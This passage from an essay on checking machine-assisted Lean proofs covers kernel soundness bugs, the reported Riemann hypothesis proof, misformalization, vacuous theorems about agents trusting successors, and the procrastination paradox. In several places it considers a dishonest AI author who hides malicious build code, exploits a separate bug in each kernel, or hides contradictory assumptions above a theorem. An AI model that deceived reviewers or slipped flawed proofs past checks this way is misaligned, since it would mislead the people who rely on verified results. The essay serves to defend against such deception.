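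- The software around the kernel has to report the kernel's verdict honestly, and the operating system and the hardware have to work.

The software around the kernel is a bigger problem than it looks, because building a Lean project runs the author's code. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to checking one particular Lean library, warns that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the library can invalidate the verification or destroy files. This risk matters much more when the proof comes from an AI system whose honesty is in question than when it comes from a colleague.

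Reviewers can avoid most of this danger by exporting the finished proof terms to a file that contains no code to run, and giving the file to a separate checker. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about the kernel, gives this as a main reason for keeping the kernel's language small, since anyone can then write a checker without trusting the rest of Lean. Reviewers also need to confirm that the exported file proves the right theorem. Rute (2025) described, on the Lean community's forum, a tool that would compare a theorem with a reference statement and a list of permitted axioms, and argued that developers should treat any failure of it as seriously as a kernel bug. Lean now has such a tool, called comparator, which the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, recommends for checking proofs that may have been written to deceive.

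Programmers have written many independent kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them on valid and faulty proofs, lists versions in Rust, Java, Fortran and COBOL. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that this variety makes cross-checking effective, since a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

Two bugs from July 2026 show how far that argument holds. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release notes for the fix, says that a malicious program could use the bug to get a proof of any statement accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Reviewers who checked an exported proof with comparator were safe.

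The other bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no "sorry" and passed the kernel, but it was wrong. It exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain data types that are defined in terms of themselves. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on de Moura's website.

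Comparator did not stop this exploit. The independent checker nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. The notes in Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledge that a single proof can do this. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* says people have found bugs this severe in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle.

Checking a proof with several independent kernels gives excellent protection against accidents, because an honest mistake is very unlikely to hit a different bug in each one. It protects less well against an author who looks for bugs, because that author can collect one exploit for each kernel. A dishonest author would also choose a better target than the Collatz conjecture. Almost everyone believes that conjecture, so a disproof of it invites suspicion, whereas a false theorem about trusting successors might look reasonable.

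But reviewers can keep the exported file, and the author cannot change it afterwards. They can check it again after every fix, and with checkers written since the proof was finished, which the author could not have studied. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, Lean FRO (2026) plans a single command that rechecks a project with every kernel that comes with Lean. It also plans to work with AI research teams that have access to next-generation models, which makes sense because AI helped find both of the July bugs.

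### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of this machinery began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out.

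Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The library is more than 400 times as long as the proof in the paper on trusting successors. Alpöge estimates that the argument fills over 250,000 pages in ordinary language, and he admits that he does not fully understand some of its methods, which come from outside his field. So nobody could vouch for the proof in the usual way, by reading it.

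The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement vouching for Alpöge's proof and for the way his code states the hypothesis (Mint, 2026). Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of the individual checks.

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Does it state the right theorem? Does it compile? Does it prove exactly that theorem? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The joint statement and Sutherland's record cover all four.

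Alpöge stated the hypothesis using Mathlib's existing one-line definition, RiemannHypothesis, which specialists had reviewed. That definition refers to Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which other people had also written. A reviewer therefore had to confirm only that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was RiemannHypothesis.

Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors. Dozens of other people compiled them too, and Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* reports that they all got the same export file of 61,570,595,788 bytes. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a separate rebuild on an isolated, offline machine that matched it byte for byte. Malicious code in the library could have behaved differently on different computers or fetched something from outside. The identical files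 show that it did neither in these builds, and that everybody was checking the same proof.

Two tools, comparator and a comparison feature in a checker called con-leche, confirmed that the file proves the five statements it is supposed to prove. These include the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. All five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a useful check that the theorem has the consequences it should.

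Several kernels then accepted the proof. Nanoda checked the whole export in about 28 minutes using 80 parallel threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of calculation steps. The joint statement also lists a checker called con-ron. Lean's official kernel had accepted each module separately.

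On 22 November two more checks with the official kernel were still running, one on the full export and one from end to end. They would mostly repeat what other checkers had already done, so their being unfinished leaves little room for doubt. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of something being wrong was approximately zero. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

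The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. That lack of understanding matters more for a theory people have to act on. Further confirmation may come from a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it, according to Understanding AI.

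Not every AI-produced result that comes with Lean code deserves the same confidence. On the day Alpöge released this proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster also posted a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that nobody had independently checked it at the time of writing and that the numerical part of the proof was not yet public. A kernel can only check what the author has formalized. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about half of which nobody had verified at release. Within days, readers found enough mistakes that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen. In a formal proof, the kernel would have rejected the line with the sign error.

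The Riemann hypothesis was also an unusually easy case in one way, because mathematicians had agreed on its statement for more than 160 years and someone other than the author had already put it into Mathlib. There is no such statement for a theory of reflective reasoning.

### Machine-checked theorems about self-reference

People have already formalized most of the classical theorems that the paper on trusting successors would need. Natarajan Shankar checked a proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem by machine in 1986. Lawrence Paulson proved both incompleteness theorems in Isabelle, a proof assistant he helped create, and described the work in *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems for the Theory of Hereditarily Finite Sets* (2014).

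The second theorem is much harder to formalize than the first. Its proof uses the same three facts about □ as Löb's theorem, including that T proves □φ → □□φ. Proving this fact requires showing that T can carry out reasoning about its own proofs, and textbooks usually leave out most of the details. Paulson simplified the work by using sets that can be built from the empty set in finitely many steps, because sentences are easier to code as sets than as numbers. In Lean, the Formalized Formal Logic project has proved both theorems for systems of arithmetic. Once the three facts are proved, a formal proof of Löb's theorem needs little more than the nine lines given earlier.

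In *Löb's Theorem* (2016), Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein used Agda, a proof assistant that, like Lean, treats statements as types and proofs as programs. They defined a small language inside Agda and formalized several versions of Löb's theorem for it. By translating each program in the small language into an Agda program, they showed that the language is consistent if Agda is.

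Under this translation, □X becomes the type of source code for programs of type X, and Löb's theorem becomes a fact about programming. A self-interpreter takes the source code of any program in its own language and produces that program's result, so it turns every □X into an X. In a language where every program finishes and Löb's theorem holds, a self-interpreter would produce an object of every type, including the empty type that stands for a contradiction, so such a language cannot have one. The Löbian obstacle arises for the same reason and prevents a controller from trusting its successor's proofs.

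Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar came closest to the problem of trusting successors in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant based on a system called higher-order logic, or HOL, and proved a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because they added an assumption that HOL itself does not contain: the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite size so big that ordinary set theory cannot prove that it exists. Their argument has three steps:

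1. Use the large cardinal to build a model of HOL inside HOL4, a collection of objects in which all of HOL's axioms are true.
2. Show that φ means the same thing inside the model as it does outside.
3. Since HOL's rules preserve truth, anything provable in HOL is true in the model, and therefore φ holds.

"Provable" here means provable in HOL without the large cardinal, while the principle itself needs the large cardinal. This is the step from T to T+1 again, implemented in working software. Fallenstein and Kumar also showed how to extend the principle with an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, using a technique designed for verifying systems that can replace themselves. A computer has checked every step of the reasoning, but people still have to decide whether to believe that the large cardinals exist.

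Logical induction is the main result in this area whose proofs seem to exist mostly on paper. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They treat the probabilities as market prices and prove that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits at bounded risk. From this they derive that the algorithm comes to trust its own future probabilities, in a precise sense that avoids the Löbian obstacle. No formalization of this work is nearly as well known as those of Gödel's theorems. There is no obvious barrier to writing one, since the traders are ordinary programs and the central construction relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, already formalized in several proof assistants.

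### Why a checker cannot prove its own soundness

Mint reports that con-leche and con-ron have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Nanoda has no such proof. Machine-checked theorems about self-reference show why people can't prove a checker's soundness without assumptions. If people could, they would have no reason to worry about kernel bugs or the consistency of Lean's theory.

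Call Lean's theory L, and let C be a checker that accepts every valid proof in L. C is sound if every statement whose proof it accepts is true. Since C accepts a proof of every statement that L proves, soundness implies □φ → φ for every statement φ, where □ now means provability in L. By Löb's theorem, L can prove □φ → φ only if it already proves φ, so L cannot prove C sound unless L is inconsistent. Lean's theory is therefore in the same position towards a full checker for Lean as the tank controller is towards its successor.

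One way around this is to use stronger assumptions than those of the logic being verified, as Fallenstein and Kumar did. John Harrison had done something similar in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). He used HOL Light, another proof assistant for higher-order logic, to prove that its own logic is consistent, with an added axiom that provides a larger infinite set.

Another way is to verify a checker for a weaker logic. Harrison also proved, without any new axiom, that higher-order logic is consistent if one leaves out its axiom of infinity, which guarantees that an infinite set exists. A similar approach is possible in Lean, which avoids paradoxes by arranging types in an endless series of levels. Each proof needs only finitely many of them, and the higher levels provide a model of the lower ones. Lean can therefore, in principle, prove the soundness of a checker that rejects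 any proof that uses levels above a fixed limit.

People can also prove only that a checker follows the rules, and assume that the rules are consistent. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* verified a type checker for Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, against a precise description of its core rules. It assumes that calculations in Coq's theory always finish, which implies that the theory is consistent. The project also found a bug that made the official checker reject some valid input, and the developers fixed it.

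The guarantees for con-leche and con-ron must also depend on an extra assumption, a limit to what the checkers accept, or a weaker notion of correctness. They are still valuable because they replace trust in a program with trust in mathematics. The July bugs were programming mistakes, and a proof that a checker follows its rules excludes mistakes of that sort. The remaining risk is that Lean's theory is itself inconsistent. Logicians have shown that this would require a contradiction in ordinary set theory extended with infinitely many large cardinals of a fairly modest kind. Set theorists have studied these cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction.

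The practical arrangement has a smaller circularity, because a Lean kernel has to check con-leche's own soundness proof. In the Lean Kernel Arena, the official kernel passes a test case called con-leche, which is apparently this development. A bug in the official kernel could in principle lead it to accept a faulty soundness proof, but the bug would have to affect that particular proof, and reviewers can check the same proof with several other kernels.

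None of this makes the checking circular in practice, because nobody trusts a kernel on the grounds that it has proved itself sound. Such a proof would be worthless as evidence, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own soundness. People trust kernels because they are small enough to read, because many programmers have tried to break them, and because independent versions agree. They trust the theory because of its relation to set theory, which they have tested for much longer. People can also use a well-understood system to justify trusting a doubtful one. *New Foundations is consistent*, a Lean project, built a model of a theory that is consistent exactly when New Foundations is. This settled the consistency of New Foundations, an unusual set theory that logicians had doubted since the 1930s, and Lean's users believed the result without needing Lean to prove itself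 consistent first.

The same reasoning gives reviewers a quick test of the paper on trusting successors. Suppose its main theorem appears to show that an agent using T, a consistent theory that includes arithmetic, can prove that everything T proves is true, and suppose the proof passes every kernel with only the three standard axioms. Löb's theorem contradicts that claim and has passed the kernels too. So the reviewers would know before reading the proof that either someone has found a new bug or the formal theorem is weaker than its explanation, and they could go straight to the statement to look for the difference.

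## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

A misformalization is a formal statement that doesn't match what people meant by it. A proof assistant's kernel can't detect one because it only checks the proof against the formal statement, so it will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

A formal statement can differ from what was meant in ways that are hard to see. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean, gives the example of 1/2 × 2. In Lean, this equals 1 if the numbers are fractions but 0 if they are natural numbers, because division of natural numbers rounds down and 1/2 becomes 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 100 − 120 is 0.

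Suppose the AI system's paper on trusting successors defines an action as safe if the tank's capacity minus its water level is at least zero afterwards. This definition is sensible in ordinary arithmetic, but if the Lean code declares both quantities as natural numbers, their difference can never be less than zero. Every action then counts as safe, including opening the inlet fully, and one line of Lean proves it. The paper's main theorem, that the rule never approves an unsafe successor, would therefore hold for any rule.

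### Valid answers to the wrong question

In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind ran an AI research agent on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's own checks left 212 answers for people to read. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them, judging 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the problem Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 were valid arguments about a different reading of the problem, often one that made it trivial.

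Most of the misreadings happened because nobody had given the agent the database's definitions, so it often picked a different, equally legitimate meaning of a technical term. In other cases the database had copied a problem wrongly, or Erdős himself had written it down wrongly. Problem 75 is about whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists. The database had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers and the agent answered it correctly, but outside experts pointed out that the paper's version was flawed. Erdős had stated the problem properly elsewhere, with a condition on the size of the graph.

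These answers were in ordinary prose, so the 50 were misread problems, not misformalizations. Lean would have helped with the 137 flawed answers. It would also have settled a disagreement over Problem 1051, where four mathematicians accepted the agent's proof and a fifth still thought one step too loose after they discussed it. It would not have caught the 50, because Lean's kernel accepts a correct proof of a misread problem.

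*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because nine of the 13 problems turned out to have solutions in the literature already. The more useful figure here is that 50 of the 63 arguments that passed a check of their logic, nearly 80%, answered the wrong question.

That share is so high partly because a misreading often makes a problem easier, and a system is more likely to solve an easy problem. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests AI systems on conjectures about integer sequences, says that misformalized statements are probably easier to resolve too. Suppose that 3 of 100 formal statements contain a mistake that makes them easy, and that a system can prove all three but only one of the other 97. Then three of its four proofs are of faulty statements, even though 97% of the statements were correct.

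An AI system that tries nearby versions of its theorem until it can prove one will tend to find versions with a mistake that makes them easier to prove first, even if it doesn't intend to. An easy proof of a theorem that people expected to be hard is therefore a reason to reread the statement.

### Erdős Problem 728

In Problem 728, n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The problem is whether, for any positive numbers ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)! and a + b is larger than n + C log n. Taken literally, this is easy. If ε is below 1, let a = b = n. Then a!·b! and n!·(a+b−n)! both equal n!·n!, so the first divides the second, and a + b = 2n, which is larger than n + C log n once n is large enough.

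On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one reading of the problem. He had obtained an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and given it to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), people on the database's forum then discussed what Erdős had meant and agreed that Barreto had only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the version they had settled on, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a new formal proof. The new theorem requires a + b − n to lie between two fixed multiples of log n, which excludes a = b = n for large n.

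Both proofs were correct, so a kernel check could not show which one to prefer. People chose the second, guided by related work. In 1968 Erdős studied the stricter condition that a!·b! divides n!, and showed that a + b then exceeds n by at most a constant multiple of log n. Even so, *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) describes the result as an answer to a strengthened version of the problem, because the original is ambiguous.

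The forum also agreed on the right statement only after somebody had proved a different one. This is common. *Formal Conjectures* describes how repeated attempts to formalize Problem 978 showed that it needed several extra conditions, which the database then added. For a theorem about trusting successors, it would be better to find any missing conditions before anyone relies on the proof.

### How formal statements go wrong

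The collection behind *Formal Conjectures* contains 7,559 statements, and its maintainers have corrected 291 misformalizations. They sort these into six types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently from the author | 9 | A misplaced bracket applies a limit to an equation instead of to a ratio |
| Semantic | A Lean type or operation behaves unexpectedly | 103 | Natural numbers include 0, and subtraction stops there |
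| Misrepresentation | The author mistranslates the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis | 140 | A missing hypothesis makes a conjecture easy to disprove |
| Implicit convention | The source leaves out a condition that experts take for granted | 23 | A problem means "for all large enough N" but does not say so |
| Reporting | The statement changes as one paper repeats another | 15 | "At most" becomes "exactly" |
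| Mathematical | The source is itself mistaken | 1 | Problem 728 |

One of the semantic errors produced a definition that nothing could satisfy. The author wanted to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, including the powers above its degree, where the coefficient is 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem about such polynomials would have been vacuous.

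About 87% of the errors came from the translation into Lean, not the source. That is mildly encouraging, because a reviewer who knows Lean can find a translation error by comparing the two texts, while finding an error in the source takes someone who knows the subject. But the 291 cases are only the ones people found, and translation errors are easier to find.

The maintainers audited 100 statements from the collection's first frozen release and found at least 14 unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the intended problem but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three made a weaker claim than the source. Half of the 100 were simple supporting statements, so the error rate among research-level statements may be higher. Reviewers who knew both Lean and the mathematics had checked every contribution but missed these errors.

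Other evidence is more favourable. *OEIS Open* reports that people reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier AI system had resolved and found no misformalizations. Those conjectures came from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, and an AI model had selected them as good candidates for automated proof. They probably needed few definitions beyond the standard ones, whereas a theorem about agents, successors and safety would need many new ones.

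### The Navier–Stokes statement

A dispute over a much more famous problem raised the same issue in September 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, and it published a Lean proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one settles it. In A and B, a fluid with no outside force acting on it always keeps flowing smoothly. In C and D, which OpenAI claimed to have proved, a fluid can break down under a smooth outside force.

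The official description of the Navier-Stokes problem explicitly allows a smooth applied force, though The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* asked whether a breakdown under an applied force meets the Institute's terms. The article also took OpenAI's decision not to claim the million-dollar prize as a sign that the company had doubts, but that is a guess about its motives. Charles Fefferman, the Princeton mathematician who wrote the description, said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The result leaves open whether a fluid can break down without any force.

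That dispute was about the informal problem, not about whether the Lean statement matches C and D, and neither article points to an error in the Lean statement. OpenAI took the statement already in the Formal Conjectures collection and changed only technical details such as the notation and the imported files. So OpenAI could not have adjusted the statement to suit its proof, but the original statement could still be wrong.

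Much depends on how the formal statement defines "smooth". Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose method OpenAI's agents built on, had already constructed breakdowns, but the forces they used were not smooth enough to meet the prize's terms. If the formal definition were too weak, the kernel might accept a theorem much closer to what they had already done. Reviewers therefore have to check Lean's definition of "smooth" and the definitions it relies on. In the comments on the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader thought a wrongly coded statement more likely than a bug in Lean, but presumed, as most people who accept the result probably do, that somebody had checked it carefully by then.

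### A theorem about self-trust that covers no agent

A theory of reflective reasoning is especially prone to vacuous theorems, because some very natural assumptions about self-trust contradict each other. Suppose that the tank controller can put the inlet in ten positions, and that it wants to build a successor that will move the inlet only after proving in T that the new position is safe. The paper's theorem has three hypotheses:

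1. T contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs.
2. Everything T proves is true.
3. For every sentence φ, T proves □φ → φ.

The theorem concludes that the controller can prove its successor will never overflow the tank, and that the successor never will.

The hypotheses look reasonable. Peano arithmetic meets the first two, and the third seems to require only that T can prove what the second assumes about it. The proof is also easy to follow. T can show that the successor moves the inlet to position a only if T proves Safe(a). By the third hypothesis, T also proves □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for each of the ten positions. T therefore proves that the successor will choose only safe positions, and by the second hypothesis this is true.

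Each step is valid, so Lean accepts the proof. But if φ is the contradiction ⊥, T proves □⊥ → ⊥ by the third hypothesis. T then proves ⊥ by Löb's theorem, so ⊥ is true by the second hypothesis, which is impossible. No T meets all three hypotheses, so the theorem applies to no controller. The same hypotheses would also imply that the successor always floods the tank.

Lean's list of axioms does not reveal the problem, because these assumptions are hypotheses of the theorem, and a theorem can have any hypotheses. The proof is a function that takes a T with the three properties and returns a proof of the conclusion. This function is well formed even if no T has those properties.

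An honest system could easily arrive at this theorem. Without the third hypothesis, the proof stops at the step from □Safe(a) to Safe(a), and Lean reports which statement is missing. Adding that statement as a hypothesis removes the error.

Weakening the hypotheses does not necessarily help. Without the second one, some theories meet the other two, but they are all inconsistent, so they prove both that every successor is safe and that every successor is unsafe.

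If the author keeps the second hypothesis and limits the third to the ten sentences Safe(a), the theorem is no longer vacuous but is still useless. By Löb's theorem, T proves Safe(a) for all ten positions, and since everything T proves is true, all ten are safe. The theorem therefore covers only controllers that have no way of overflowing the tank.

The theorem does apply to real cases if the controller reasons in T+1 and its successor in T. In the Lean code, that version might differ from the vacuous one only in the letter that indicates which system □ refers to. The theorem would not support a claim in the paper's explanation that the controller can trust successors as strong as itself.

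### Testing a formal statement

The most direct test for a vacuous theorem is to ask for an example that meets its hypotheses, with a Lean proof that it does. For the self-trust theorem, an author who tries Peano arithmetic will be able to prove that it meets the first two hypotheses but not the third, and will learn that the third is the problem.

The example has to be nontrivial. When the third hypothesis covers only the ten sentences, even a tank that cannot overflow because its inlet is too narrow meets every condition. Reviewers should therefore ask for an example in which the controller has at least one unsafe action available and a successor can do something the controller had not worked out in advance.

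If Lean's theory is consistent, Lean cannot prove without an extra axiom that a theory as strong as its own meets the second hypothesis, just as it cannot prove that a full checker for itself is sound. Reviewers can still use a weaker theory as an example to show that the theorem is not vacuous, and decide separately whether they believe the stronger theory meets that hypothesis.

Reviewers can test definitions in much the same way, by proving things that ought to follow from them. Trying to prove that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have immediately exposed the faulty definition of such polynomials. Testing that a water level of 120 in a tank of capacity 100 counts as unsafe would expose the mistake with subtraction. More than a third of the statements in the *Formal Conjectures* collection support the others in this way, including 2,144 tests. A good set of tests includes cases that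 should fail as well as cases that should pass, because a definition that counts everything as safe would pass any test that used only safe cases.

To find mistakes that people didn't think to test for, the maintainers of the collection regularly have AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs, try to prove and disprove the statements. When it succeeds on an open problem, this is usually because the problem was misformalized. For example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft version of Erdős Problem 918 that used "exactly" instead of "at most".

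Reviewers can use the same method on the paper on trusting successors, giving a proving system the theorem's hypotheses and asking it to derive a contradiction. For the self-trust theorem, this takes one use of Löb's theorem, which people have already formalized, so a good prover would probably find the contradiction in moments. Failure to find a contradiction is weaker evidence, since the shortest derivation of one may be a million lines long. Reviewers should also use a different system from the one that wrote the paper, because the original system might miss the same errors again or have reasons not to look for them.

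Two teams can also write the formal statement separately, each working only from the prose explanation, and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If they can't prove one direction, the case that blocks the proof usually shows where the two readings differ. This catches slips such as a wrong quantifier or the wrong kind of number, but not a mistake in the explanation itself. Everyone who faithfully formalized Problem 75 from the flawed paper would have produced equivalent but wrong statements. And if AI systems do the formalizing, two copies of one model may misread a sentence in the same way.

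Translating Lean into ordinary mathematics can help readers who don't know Lean. Sothanaphan worked with ChatGPT to translate the Lean proof of Problem 728, and then checked the result by hand. For checking that a formal statement says what was meant, the theorem and its definitions matter more than the proof. The translator should not have seen the original explanation, or the translation may repeat it.

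Once people are satisfied with a statement, comparator can confirm that the finished proof proves exactly that statement. This matters because a Lean file can add assumptions to a theorem from outside its visible text. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) mentions contradictory assumptions placed above a theorem as a simple way to make a worthless proof look convincing. Comparator would reject such a proof because the reference statement lacks those assumptions. But, as Rute notes, somebody trustworthy has to write the reference statement, and it could be a misformalization too.

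### When nobody has stated the theorem before

The Riemann hypothesis had a reference statement in Lean that nearly everyone trusted. In December 2025, eleven months before the proof appeared, Elliot Glazer wrote in Rute's discussion that people had thoroughly scrutinised it. Thousands of other theorems depend on the library that contains its definitions, so a mistake there is likely to cause problems for someone.

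Formal statements written before their proofs have also helped confirm newer results. According to *Formal Conjectures*, formal proofs of statements already in its collection confirmed two results from 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to Hopf's problem about the six-dimensional sphere.

Timothy Chow, another mathematician in the discussion, thinks a theorem from an ordinary preprint is considerably harder to deal with than a famous conjecture. He argues that even if the author is honest and helpful, an average referee will struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one in the text. He suggested setting that problem aside and working on famous conjectures first.

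The paper on trusting successors is a hard case under Chow's distinction. The AI system writes the explanation, the definitions and the theorem, so comparator has no independent reference to use. Nobody else has built on the definitions, and there are few known results that a correct version must imply. The statement is also long, because it has to include definitions of agents, successors, approval and safety. If it depends on thirty new definitions and each has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 26%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

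People could recover some protection by writing part of the statement themselves before the AI system starts work. The *Formal Conjectures* collection does this for problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. The theorem refers to a placeholder, which the solver has to fill in and then prove has the required properties. A company could define the tank, the successors and safety in Lean, so that the system couldn't change what counts as safe. The company would leave a placeholder for the approval rule and require a proof that the rule never approves an unsafe successor.

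As it stands, that requirement has a trivial solution, like the first version of Problem 728. A rule that approves nothing never approves anything unsafe. The company would have to add that the rule approves at least some useful successors, such as a faster copy of the controller, and it might need several attempts to rule out every trivial solution. The company might also ask for too much. If it requires the controller to prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ in its own system, then by Löb's theorem no consistent theory can comply, and the AI system can honestly return at most a proof that the request is impossible.

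## Checking that the definitions are the right ones

Suppose the paper on trusting successors has passed every check so far. Several kernels accept the proof, the formal theorem matches its explanation, and Lean confirms that some system meets the hypotheses. The theory can still be wrong if its definition of trust allows agents to do something nobody wants. Comparing the formal text with the prose won't reveal this, because both contain the same bad definition.

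Researchers in this field have already made this kind of mistake. From 2013 onwards, people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed several formal definitions of self-trust and proved theorems about them. The theorems were correct, but they or their colleagues later found that the definitions had missed something.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that starts in T+3 can approve only three successors in a row. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents offered a way to remove this limit. It described an endless sequence of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each Tₙ proves that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. An agent that reasons in Tₙ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁. All the systems are consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent. Since the sequence exists, theorems about it are not vacuous.

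Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, wrote up a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that shows what is wrong with such sequences. Imagine an endless line of agents, in which agent n reasons in Tₙ. There is one button, and the agents' goal is that somebody presses it at some time. They don't care when. Each agent follows a rule that looks careful: if it can prove that some later agent will press the button, it leaves the button alone, and otherwise it presses it. Agent n now reasons as follows:

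1. Agent n+1 will either press the button or leave it.
2. If agent n+1 presses it, then some agent after agent n presses it.
3. If agent n+1 leaves it, then agent n+1 has found a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that some agent further down the line presses it.
4. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.
5. So if agent n+1 leaves the button, some agent further down the line presses it.
6. Either way, some agent after agent n presses the button.

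This is a proof in Tₙ, so agent n does not press the button. Every other agent has the same proof with different numbers, so nobody ever presses it.

Line 4 is the assumption that fails. Lines 1 to 3 follow from the agents' rule, and lines 5 and 6 are ordinary logic. But Tₙ₊₁ proves that some later agent presses the button, which is false because none does. The same is true of every system in the line, so each one is wrong to trust the next. Each agent relies on the next and none relies on anything that somebody has actually done, a mistake that a commenter under *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes as an induction without a base case.

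A consistent system can prove something false. Logicians call a system sound if it proves only true statements, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem, but the axiom is false. The claim about the button is similarly safe from contradiction, because even if a million agents leave the button alone, a later one could still press it. Yudkowsky's note shows that systems in such a sequence have only nonstandard models, which are structures containing extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. In such a structure, the agent who presses the button has one of the extra numbers, and no real agent presses it.

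A closely related result in logic is that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) study such sequences in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, …". The button argument shows why the result holds. If the agents may search for proofs for as long as they like, "some later agent presses the button" means that there is an agent for which no proof, however long, justifies leaving the button unpressed. This statement has the form that 2-consistency covers.

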